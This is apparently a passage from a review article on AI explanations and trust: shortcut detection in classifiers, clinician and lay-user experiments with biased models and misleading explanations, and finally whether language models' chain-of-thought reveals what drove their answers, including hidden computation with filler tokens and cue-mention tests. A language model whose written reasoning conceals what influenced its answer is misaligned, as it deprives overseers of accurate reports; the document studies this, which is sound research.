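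The method was applied to MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but this doesn't show that a particular classifier uses the word. Of ten patterns the program found in the data, the editing test confirmed nine as shortcuts in a BERT classifier and six in a RoBERTa classifier. It confirmed no shortcuts in sentiment classifiers.

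UNMASK runs an intervention test on every candidate, and nobody has to interpret a feature. But it can find only patterns that someone could write as a short piece of code, so it is better suited to a cue like the word "never" than to one like flattery. It also relies on a second language model to judge whether the edited text has kept its meaning.

Ravuru and Srivastava also found spurious patterns in data for evaluating reward models, but they ran only the first stages of the method there, so they did not test whether any reward model uses those patterns. *IR³* (2026) addresses the same problem by reconstructing a reward function and using a sparse autoencoder to express the reward as a weighted sum of internal feature activations. An analyst can then look for a feature that raises the reward but is unrelated to the answer's quality.

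An analyst still has to interpret the features correctly. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) started from a reward signal and examined two of the features that best separated the two classes of examples. One clearly responded to mathematical symbols. The other was most active on words such as "think", "formula" and "remember", but also on common function words, so its meaning remained uncertain. The paper does not claim that either feature causes the model's reasoning.

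## Clinicians shown heatmaps from a deliberately biased model

A heatmap that exposes a model's shortcut protects patients only if the clinician reading it acts on what it shows. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) tested whether hospital clinicians do. The study used models built to rely on irrelevant cues, with heatmaps that visibly highlighted the wrong parts of a chest X-ray. Clinicians made far more mistakes when they saw these models' predictions, and adding the heatmaps did not reliably help.

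The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

### How the researchers built the biased models

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read about patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous condition in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes.

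Each participant worked through nine cases:

1. Two cases without AI, which gave the baseline accuracy.
2. Six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one.
3. One case with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. They did not tell anyone which type of model had produced a prediction.

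Both types of model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. There were three biased models, and each participant saw only one of them. The trial's registration record, which the website Syfrah reproduces, gives the rule for each:

| Diagnosis | When the biased model always gave a high score |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
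| COPD | The X-ray had gone through a pre-processing filter |

Each model was biased for only one diagnosis, and participants saw standard predictions for the other two. The COPD rule resembles the hospital markers that misled the COVID-19 classifiers, because the filter is an artefact of how someone handled the image.

For the pneumonia rule, the researchers trained a network to predict a patient's age from the X-ray and presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM and showed one whenever a score was above 50. In an example published by the University of Michigan, the standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia covers part of a lung. The age network's heatmap highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of old age.

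In an interview in The Hospitalist, Jabbour said that the biased models' heatmaps highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease. The team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. But a clinician might notice that the bright areas were odd without suspecting the filter, because a filter changes the whole picture.

In Adebayo and colleagues' blind test, the heatmaps of shortcut models and normal models often looked alike. Jabbour and colleagues deliberately made the difference obvious, so their study mainly tests what people do with a revealing heatmap. It also measures reliance through the diagnoses people made, whereas the blind test asked for ratings.

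### What happened to the diagnoses

Without AI, participants got 73.0% of their assessments right. The table shows how that changed with each type of prediction:

| Prediction shown | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

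Participants started 23 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the biased predictions removed about half of that advantage. The registered definition of accuracy counts all three assessments for each patient, so two of every three assessments counted in the biased cases came with standard predictions. This suggests that accuracy on the affected diagnosis fell by much more than 11.3 points.

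Most of the harm came from lower specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Following the model would likely lower specificity, because each biased rule produced high scores whether or not the disease was present.

Accuracy on the biased cases was about 2.3 points higher with heatmaps than without them (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The data are compatible with heatmaps lowering accuracy slightly, having no effect, or preventing up to almost two thirds of the 11.3-point loss. The interval implies a standard error of about 2.5 points, which would give the study roughly a four in five chance of detecting a true benefit of 7 points, but it would usually miss a benefit of 3.

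The study found no reliable evidence that heatmaps protected clinicians from the model's bias, but it does not rule out moderate protection. It gives strong evidence against full protection, because participants with heatmaps still did clearly worse than they had without AI. They had the same clinical information as before, so they could have matched their baseline by ignoring the model.

Without heatmaps, participants were 14.2 points more accurate with the standard model than with the biased one, and with heatmaps the gap was 13.5 points. It should have narrowed considerably if the heatmaps had led people to discount the biased predictions. There is also no sign that heatmaps increased over-reliance. If they had made people follow every prediction more often, accuracy should have risen with the standard model and fallen further with the biased one, but the estimates rose slightly with both.

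### What participants knew about biased AI

Nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. Someone who has never heard of shortcuts may see a heatmap highlight the collarbone and conclude that the heatmap is wrong, without realizing that the prediction is worthless. The researchers also suggest that participants needed more training and experience with explanations, and that a text description might convey what a model is doing better than a picture.

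The study can't show whether a warning would have helped, because none of its six groups received one. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, a warning led people to reject the shortcut model only when they also saw scores for named concepts. This fits the suggestion that people need to be told what the cue is, although that test was about dog breeds, not patients.

The study's sample and setting also limit its findings. The participants had a median age of 34, younger than the average clinician, and they answered a web survey instead of treating patients. The researchers chose clinicians who make treatment decisions and acknowledge that other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better.

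### Studies of average accuracy

Other studies reported better results for explanations, but most used an ordinary model and measured average accuracy, which alone does not show whether trust is calibrated.

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of a type of brain tumour called glioma, from grade II and III gliomas. Of these, 29 completed the survey of 25 MRI scans. For each scan, they gave their own answer, answered again after seeing the model's prediction, and gave a final answer after seeing a SmoothGrad heatmap. The researchers had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it scored highest on their measure of faithfulness.

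Clinicians averaged 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. The first increase was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the second was not (p = 0.35).

The model was right on 22 of the 25 scans, or 88%, so a neurosurgeon who accepted every prediction would also have scored 88%. A neurosurgeon who accepted 20 of the 22 right predictions and rejected two of the three wrong ones would have had the same score, despite being much better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The averages can't distinguish these two cases, and three errors are too few to measure over-reliance well. But Jin and colleagues found that participants changed their answers only when they disagreed with the model, so the improvement came mainly from moving towards its predictions. The neurosurgeons did not meaningfully outperform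 the model in either condition.

Participants also rated how well each heatmap agreed with their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The researchers published four examples to illustrate different combinations:

| Model's prediction | Average rating of the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Correct | 7.27 |
| Correct | 3.13 |
| Incorrect | 4.13 |
| Incorrect | 6.65 |

A heatmap can therefore look sensible when the prediction is scored as wrong, or look wrong when the prediction is correct. Four selected examples don't show how often this happens, and the researchers question the reference diagnosis for the last scan. They attribute the lack of benefit to what the heatmaps leave out. A bright region doesn't describe a clinical feature or give a reason for the prediction, so a doctor has little to dispute.

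Explanations in medical terms might do better in that respect. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested a system that names the features dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles and marks where it finds them. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 skin images with only the system's predictions, then again with its explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of melanomas they identified) and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%.

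That increase of 2.8 points was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. If the second phase had made no difference, a split between better and worse at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time. The test that Chanda and colleagues used gives stronger evidence because it also takes the size of each change into account.

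As in the wolf experiment, participants always saw the explanations second and there was no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from a second look at the images. The study also didn't use a deliberately biased model, and the overall figures don't separate the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Eye-tracking showed that dermatologists fixed their gaze on more points when they disagreed with the system. This may reflect closer scrutiny, but it doesn't show that the predictions they rejected were the wrong ones.

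The system learned to produce its explanations from dermatologists' annotations, so the explanations are probably plausible. A gain in average accuracy is still useful when the model is sound, but it provides little reassurance about a model that relies on a shortcut, especially if the explanations sound equally professional in both cases.

### Faulty explanations for insulin doses

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 cases, first without AI, then with a recommended dose, and finally with that dose and a list of factors that had raised or lowered it. A panel of three specialists provided the reference doses.

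| Assistance | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation did not reduce the error by a statistically significant amount compared with the recommended dose alone. Clinicians' confidence increased at both steps. These averages don't show whether clinicians became more confident about good doses than about bad ones.

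In a further test with ten cases, the researchers used the same procedure but with false explanations. They shuffled the factors and their contributions, so a factor might appear with another's effect. Experts checked that none of the results happened to make medical sense, and the researchers did not warn the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases became a loss, particularly for the four clinicians with one to three years of experience.

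The content of the explanations therefore mattered, since a list beside the dose did not produce the same benefit by itself. But the test is nearly the reverse of the one by Jabbour and colleagues, which paired an accurate heatmap with a misleading prediction. This one paired a false explanation with the system's usual recommendation. A clinician who rejected a good dose because its explanation was nonsensical would have lost accuracy for an understandable reason.

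He and colleagues combined dose accuracy and confidence into a single benefit score, so a lower score might mean worse doses, less confidence or both. The test shows that some clinicians are sensitive to the quality of an explanation, but not that they can use a faithful one to identify a bad recommendation. With only eight participants, the comparison between junior and senior clinicians is also very uncertain. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a study of skin disease led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found effects that varied with expertise.

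### Separating correct advice from incorrect advice

A 2024 study in *Radiology* was better designed to measure calibration. Physicians assessed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant, which was correct in some cases and incorrect in others. According to RSNA's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, the advice came with either a local explanation, which highlighted important parts of the image, or a global one, which showed similar images.

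The Radiological Society of North America, which publishes *Radiology*, summarised the result as a warning that physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area of an X-ray (RSNA, 2024). Jabbour and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that heatmaps increased reliance on biased predictions. But they compared showing heatmaps with showing no explanation, while the *Radiology* study compared two kinds of explanation.

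### The quality of the evidence as a whole

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had only ten clinicians. They rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and eight as low, although these counts add up to 52, not 51. Any study with fewer than ten clinicians automatically counted as high risk, and the reviewers admit that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

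The study by Jabbour and colleagues can't be among the 51 in the review, because it had 457 participants and the largest reviewed study had 118. Its sample is more than half the size of the reviewed studies' combined total of 861 evaluators. According to the review, the 118 participants were not experts.

The review also counted how many studies found a positive effect on each outcome, using only those that measured the outcome explicitly:

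| Outcome | Studies measuring it | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Safety, including over-reliance | 6 | 2 |

The review counts a trust result as "positive" if trust went up, whether or not it became better calibrated, so those 24 studies can't all be counted as successes. The count for diagnostic decisions also needs care, because Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results, although 5.2 of those six percentage points came before the heatmap appeared. They acknowledge elsewhere in the review that the heatmap added no significant improvement.

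The six safety studies are the most relevant to shortcuts, because they examined what happens when the AI is wrong or when people may accept its advice uncritically. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both positive studies used explanations designed to counter over-reliance, such as contrasting arguments for the clinician to judge. In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it had been deliberately made to misclassify. In the other, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy.

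Of the 51 studies, 37 used heatmaps or similar methods that score parts of the input. The review found the effect of these methods on decisions and over-reliance less clear than their effect on clinicians' opinions. It found more encouraging results for explanations based on examples or named concepts. Few studies compared methods directly on wrong predictions, so these results justify testing such explanations with a biased model but don't show that they would have protected the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

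Only one of the eight low-risk studies observed an AI system in live use. In that study, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their ordinary work and did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate. Clinicians may therefore be less easily swayed at work than in an online survey. If so, the 11.3-point drop overstates the harm from a biased model. But physicians who ignore the AI also lose the benefit of its correct predictions.

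## Lay users shown explanations that look sensible, and warnings about limits

The heatmaps in the clinicians' study looked wrong, and they did not reliably protect the clinicians from the biased model. But a model that relies on a shortcut may also have an explanation that looks right. To measure how such explanations affect people, researchers need to vary how sensible the explanation looks while keeping the model's accuracy the same. Otherwise, people may be responding to a more accurate model instead of a more sensible explanation.

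### Explanations that match human logic

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed users a simulated classifier's explanations for pictures of cats and dogs. They decided in advance which pictures the classifier would get wrong, and drew its explanations by hand as red boxes over parts of each picture. The strong explanations marked features that people use to tell the animals apart, such as ears, snouts and paws. The weak ones marked the background or a vague patch of fur. They checked the explanations with 14 people and redrew or dropped any that too few of them rated as intended.

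The main experiment split 60 university students into six groups, which differed in the system's accuracy on the pictures (95% or 70%) and in the explanations that came with it (strong, weak or none). Each participant reviewed 40 pictures with the system's labels. They then predicted whether the system would correctly classify each of 50 new pictures, shown without labels or explanations. The share they expected it to get right gave an indirect measure of perceived accuracy. Finally, they estimated its accuracy directly as a percentage.

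Participants who had seen weak explanations underestimated the system. On the new pictures, they expected fewer correct answers than participants who had seen strong explanations (p < 0.01) or none (p < 0.001). The type of explanation accounted for 28.5% of the variation in how far people misjudged the accuracy. It accounted for only 13% in the direct estimates, where the weak group differed significantly only from the group without explanations. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether the system was right 95% or 70% of the time.

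Users shown sensible explanations did not rate the system as measurably more accurate than users shown none, but those shown odd explanations rated it as less accurate. With only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from sensible explanations.

The result still matters for anyone who wants to show users the expected reasoning, because a developer could make users think a model is more accurate by replacing odd-looking explanations with sensible-looking ones, without changing the model. This could happen even if the odd explanations were the faithful ones. Nourani and colleagues acknowledge that a model may really use a patch of grass.

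The participants' doubts were less clearly a mistake. They underestimated the system's accuracy on pictures from the collection they had just reviewed, but a classifier that really relied on the background would probably do worse on pictures from elsewhere, so some suspicion would be reasonable. The experiment's scoring could not reflect this, because it compared their estimates only with the accuracy they had already observed.

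### Leaving out the objectionable features

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested what happens when an explanation hides reasoning that people would object to. Their classifier predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime, using court records of about 32,000 defendants in the United States. The participants were law students who were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, so they knew more about bail than most lay users.

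The researchers first asked 47 students which features such a model should and shouldn't use. The students most clearly favored leaving out race and gender and including previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored the other two. It was right on 83.3% of the test cases. Because it consisted of readable if-then rules, the researchers could show the classifier itself to some participants and find out whether people trusted it once they knew how it worked.

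They also generated three explanations, each a separate set of rules that imitated the classifier's decisions. They measured how well an explanation E matched the classifier B by its fidelity:

fidelity = 1 − P[E(x) ≠ B(x)]

Fidelity is the share of defendants for whom the explanation and the classifier give the same answer. An explanation with high fidelity can still be wrong about which features the classifier uses, as the paper proves with a simple example. Suppose an acceptable feature and a prohibited one always have the same value. The classifier outputs "yes" when the prohibited feature is zero or more, and the explanation outputs "yes" when the acceptable feature is zero or more. The two agree on every case, so fidelity is 100%, but the explanation uses the wrong feature. Real features seldom match this closely, but a postcode, for example, can reveal a lot about race. An explanation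 can therefore replace a prohibited feature with an acceptable one that correlates with it, just as a classifier can use snow to recognise a wolf.

Forty-one of the students then each saw one version and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| Version shown | Race and gender appear | Jail and court history appear | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
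| Explanation with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with both pairs | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with acceptable pair only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, and the students' written reasons confirmed this. The researchers had told them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race or gender trusted the model anyway. About ten people saw each version, so the two lowest percentages probably represent one person each. The gap between those and the two highest is still too wide to attribute to chance, though the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance.

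This result need not conflict with the finding that sensible explanations earned no extra credit for the cat-and-dog system, because Lakkaraju and Bastani had no group that judged the classifier without any explanation. They compared hiding the objectionable reasoning with revealing it. In both experiments, people marked a model down when they saw reasoning they disliked. The law students also saw none of the model's predictions, so they had little besides the explanation to judge it by.

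Another six students could explore the model by asking for different explanations, such as one showing how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and a user would have to think to ask about race.

### When users can see the mistakes

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, gave people more evidence about the model. Participants first sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive. They then sorted 15 "very similar" tweets with a classifier's answers beside them. The two sets were actually identical, so the researchers could see when the classifier had changed someone's mind. After excluding incomplete responses and people who failed an attention check, they had 286 participants, about 32 in each of nine groups.

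The groups differed in the classifier's accuracy (97%, 76% or 3%) and in the explanation they saw. Some participants saw highlights on the four words that mattered most to the classifier, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlights. To check that the highlights were faithful, the researchers deleted all the other words in each tweet and ran the classifier again. Its answer stayed the same for at least 97% of tweets when the four most important words were kept, compared with 72% to 77% when four random words were kept.

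Participants then filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the classifier. The table gives the average scores, along with the share of opportunities in which people abandoned a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one:

| Accuracy and explanation | Trust score | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, chosen words | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97%, random words | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97%, none | 3.0 | 6% |
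| 76%, chosen words | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76%, random words | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76%, none | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3%, chosen words | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3%, random words | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3%, none | 2.0 | 9% |

Accuracy affected the trust scores more than the explanations did. No version of a less accurate classifier got a higher trust score than any version of a more accurate one. Explanations never raised the score, and random highlighting lowered it for the 76% classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that a good explanation can't trick users into trusting a bad classifier.

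That conclusion holds for this experiment, but the bad classifier was wrong on nearly every tweet that participants had just sorted for themselves, because the researchers had trained it with the labels reversed. Reversing its answers would have given the right label about 97% of the time, yet participants rated it as unpredictable. With a model that relies on a shortcut, users would see few mistakes on familiar examples, so they would have less reason to doubt a sensible explanation.

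The behaviour of people who used the 97% classifier is more worrying. Those who saw no explanation reported the most trust but seldom accepted its wrong answers. Those who saw faithful highlighting reported less trust but over-relied on the classifier more, accepting wrong answers six times as often. The sixfold difference is a rough estimate because a classifier this accurate gave each person about one wrong answer to accept. Papenmeier and colleagues call these behavioural results ambiguous. *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), the master's thesis on the same experiment, also describes the ratings and the behaviour as conflicting evidence.

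Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that people's trust in a model generally depended more on its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed than on its confidence in its predictions. The same was true of their willingness to follow the model, especially once they had seen how it performed.

### Telling users about a model's limits

Users often can't tell for themselves how accurate a model is. Someone who photographs a mole with a phone app, for example, does not find out straight away whether the app was right. Explaining the model's weaknesses before people start using it may help.

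Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people from a sample representative of the UK population. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Each participant judged a model's predictions for 15 skin lesions. All of them saw the same type of panel:

- a photograph of the lesion
- a melanoma score from 0 to 100
- a reliability score, which was low when the image was unlike those the model had learned from
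- a heatmap made with integrated gradients, with an outline of the lesion drawn by experts.

The researchers varied the introduction. Everyone received general information about medical AI, the panel and the warning signs of skin cancer, and a low-information group received nothing more. Other groups also saw two examples of confident predictions, two of unconfident ones, or one of each. The limitations group saw one of each, then a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction and the heatmap.

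For each case, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and to estimate its accuracy. The trust and trustworthiness ratings were so closely correlated (0.93) that the researchers combined them. Participants also completed a general questionnaire about trust in the system. To encourage careful answers, the researchers offered a £1.50 bonus to the 10% who estimated accuracy best.

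The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's judgement and a measure of the model's performance. For example, if someone's average trust was 70 out of 100 and the model was right on 60% of the cases they saw, they were off by 10 points. The team repeated the analysis with six performance measures, including precision (the share of melanoma predictions that were correct) and recall (the share of melanomas the model found).

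Only the limitations group reliably differed from the low-information group in calibration, and only in the case-by-case ratings. The difference was significant for three of the six measures when participants rated trust and for four when they estimated accuracy. On the general questionnaire, the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for differences between participants, such as their general tendency to trust AI.

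Surprisingly, participants who had seen the limitations demonstrated gave higher ratings. Their average trust was about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 in the low-information group, and their accuracy estimates were about 6 points higher. A separate check found that they had taken in the warning. The higher ratings were closer to the model's performance on some measures but not on others, so the warning did not consistently improve calibration.

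It is also hard to attribute the difference between the limitations group and the low-information group to the warning itself, because the limitations group received the most information and the low-information group saw no examples. A fairer comparison is between the limitations group and the group that saw the same kinds of example without the demonstration. Their average ratings did not differ significantly.

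### The influence of the cases people saw

Ventura and colleagues also randomly assigned each participant to one of five sets of 15 cases, which contained different mixtures of right and wrong predictions. The sets explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introductions did:

| Judgement | Ratings: case set | Ratings: added by introduction | Calibration: case set | Calibration: added by introduction |
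|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questionnaire | 0.2% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Trust, case by case | 6.4% | 5.4% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% | 33.1% | 3.1% |

The researchers take this as a sign that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But part of the effect may come from how they measured calibration. If everyone rated every case 70, participants whose model was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, and those whose model was right 50% of the time would be off by 20 points. The case set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed any difference in quality.

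The raw ratings are a better guide because they do not depend on the model's performance in this way. The case sets explained 6% to 7% of the variation in the case-by-case ratings, not much more than the introductions added. This suggests that people responded slightly to what they saw.

The researchers found no sign that participants became better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases. They couldn't fit a reliable statistical model of calibration over time, so they relied on changes in trust. Trust fell slightly, but the trend was no longer significant once they accounted for the introductions. This is not very surprising, because participants never learned which predictions were right and had to judge from the scores, the heatmap and a short lesson on skin cancer. Users who get feedback might learn more.

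The study also can't show whether the heatmap helped or harmed calibration, because everyone saw one.

### Greater acceptance of both right and wrong answers

The largest experiment on explanations for lay users included a group that saw no explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers and analysed about 100 in each condition. They criticised earlier studies that had found explanations helpful because the model in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have improved their decisions. In one of those studies, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time.

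Bansal and colleagues instead chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. In two tasks, participants decided whether 50 reviews, of either beers or books, were positive or negative. The model was right on 84% of them, and people working alone had scored 87% and 85% in pilot studies. In the third task, participants answered 20 logic questions like those in law school admission tests. The model scored 65% on these, and people in a pilot had scored 67%. Participants earned a bonus for high accuracy, and in the review tasks they could not get it by accepting all of the model's answers. After each example, they learned whether they had been right.

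Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted words or phrases that supported the model's answer, and sometimes others that supported the opposite answer. For logic questions, they were short written arguments prepared by one of the researchers.

On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words supporting its answer. The difference between 89% and 88% was not significant, and the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. Highlights chosen by a person did not help significantly more than those generated by LIME, so the quality of the automatic explanations was probably not the main problem.

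On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages did not show. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation in both cases, as in the invented example at the start, where reliance rose but decisions did not improve.

Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the model's mistakes on these reviews easy to spot, and may have learned to rely on it less. That fits the evidence that people respond strongly to errors they can see, but the researchers note that other differences between the tasks might be responsible.

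Confidence was also hard to improve on because it was already a good guide to the model's mistakes. In each review task, the model made eight mistakes on 50 examples, seven of them among the 25 on which it was least confident. It was therefore wrong on 28% of the less confident half and 4% of the other half.

The researchers tried to use this pattern in an "adaptive" explanation, which gave arguments for both answers when the model's confidence was low and for only one when it was high. People agreed with the model less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When a question has several options, a user who doubts a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

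A more recent experiment found a similar effect with a system whose explanations should have exposed its mistakes. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate the suitability of six job applicants from 0% to 100%. Participants read each applicant's CV alongside a score from an algorithm. The score was accurate for three applicants, but the researchers had lowered it by 40% for the other three.

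Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. For one applicant, the chart showed the final grade and English skills lowering the score, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers expected people to compare the chart with the CV and reject the score.

The bar-chart explanations made little difference to people's final ratings when the algorithm's score was accurate. When the score was too low, people who saw explanations gave final ratings closer to it than people who did not. They also reported understanding the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). Participants trusted the inaccurate scores less on average, but the explanations did not lower their trust further.

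### Making mistakes easier to catch

Explanations can increase over-reliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that they reduced it when they made the model's answer easier to check. This happened even though nothing forced people to think about the explanations. The researchers argue that the result depends on how much effort it takes to do the task without help and to check the explanation.

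An invented example shows why this would matter. Suppose a model is right on 80% of cases, a correct decision earns the user 10 pence, and careful checking always catches a mistake. Checking gains the user an average of 2 pence per case (20% of 10 pence). If it takes a minute and the user values a minute at 6 pence, checking costs more than it gains, so it makes sense to accept every answer. If an explanation shortens the check to ten seconds, it costs 1 penny and becomes worthwhile. The user's willingness to work and the model's accuracy are the same in both situations.

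Many explanations fail partly because they don't make the answer easier to check. If a program highlights the sentence in a contract that contains a deadline, the user can quickly confirm the deadline. But if it highlights the most positive words in a beer review, the user still has to read everything, because a negative ending may outweigh them. Bansal and colleagues point out that someone might stop after a highlighted first sentence and miss the ending. A heatmap of a skin lesion helps even less, because few lay users could tell from the bright areas whether the lesion is a melanoma.

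This account doesn't explain the results for job applicants as easily. Anyone could have compared the bar for English skills with the CV on the same page, which seems fairly easy. People may still have thought it too much trouble, or they may have taken the chart as proof that the algorithm had already read the CV properly. Hunsicker and colleagues did not vary how hard the explanation was to check, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

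Another approach is to have users commit to their own answer before they see the model's, whereas an ordinary interface shows the recommendation from the start. If the two answers differ, the user has a reason to look more closely. This is an example of a "cognitive forcing function", an interface feature that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such features.

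Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. But people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. A company that chose its interface by asking users which one they trusted most could therefore reject the one that best protected them from the model's mistakes.

Committing to an answer first helps only if the user's own answer is reasonably accurate, and a lay person's guess about a mole may not be. Even on an easy task, people can abandon a correct answer, as some did after sorting the tweets for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people with a high "need for cognition", those who enjoy mental effort, benefited more than others. The method therefore helped least the people who are least inclined to check a model's answer.

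## Written reasoning from language models and how far readers trust it

Heatmaps and feature displays need special software, and many also need access to the model's weights. A language model can write out its reasoning in the same window as its answer, so written reasoning is the display most users are now likely to see. It is often a "chain of thought", a series of steps the model writes before its answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write especially long chains by rewarding them for good answers. Depending on the product, the user may see the whole chain, a summary of it, or an explanation the model writes afterwards.

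A language model's written reasoning is part of its output. The model generates text one token at a time and calculates each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far, so the written steps can affect the answer. But the calculation takes place in the model's activations, and the text may leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers have to read the activations by other means, such as sparse autoencoders.

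Language models can do some useful calculation without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared models' accuracy with and without filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on an arithmetic task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. A reader could not have learned from the filler how the model reached its answers. The effect varied between models, and GPT-5.2 gained three points on the arithmetic task but lost two on multiplication.

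### Slipping a cue into the prompt

To find out whether written reasoning reveals a cue, researchers run an intervention test on the prompt:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

The result is a mention rate:

mention rate = (switches where the reasoning mentions the cue) / (all switches to the cued answer)

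For example, if a cue changes 40 of 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%.

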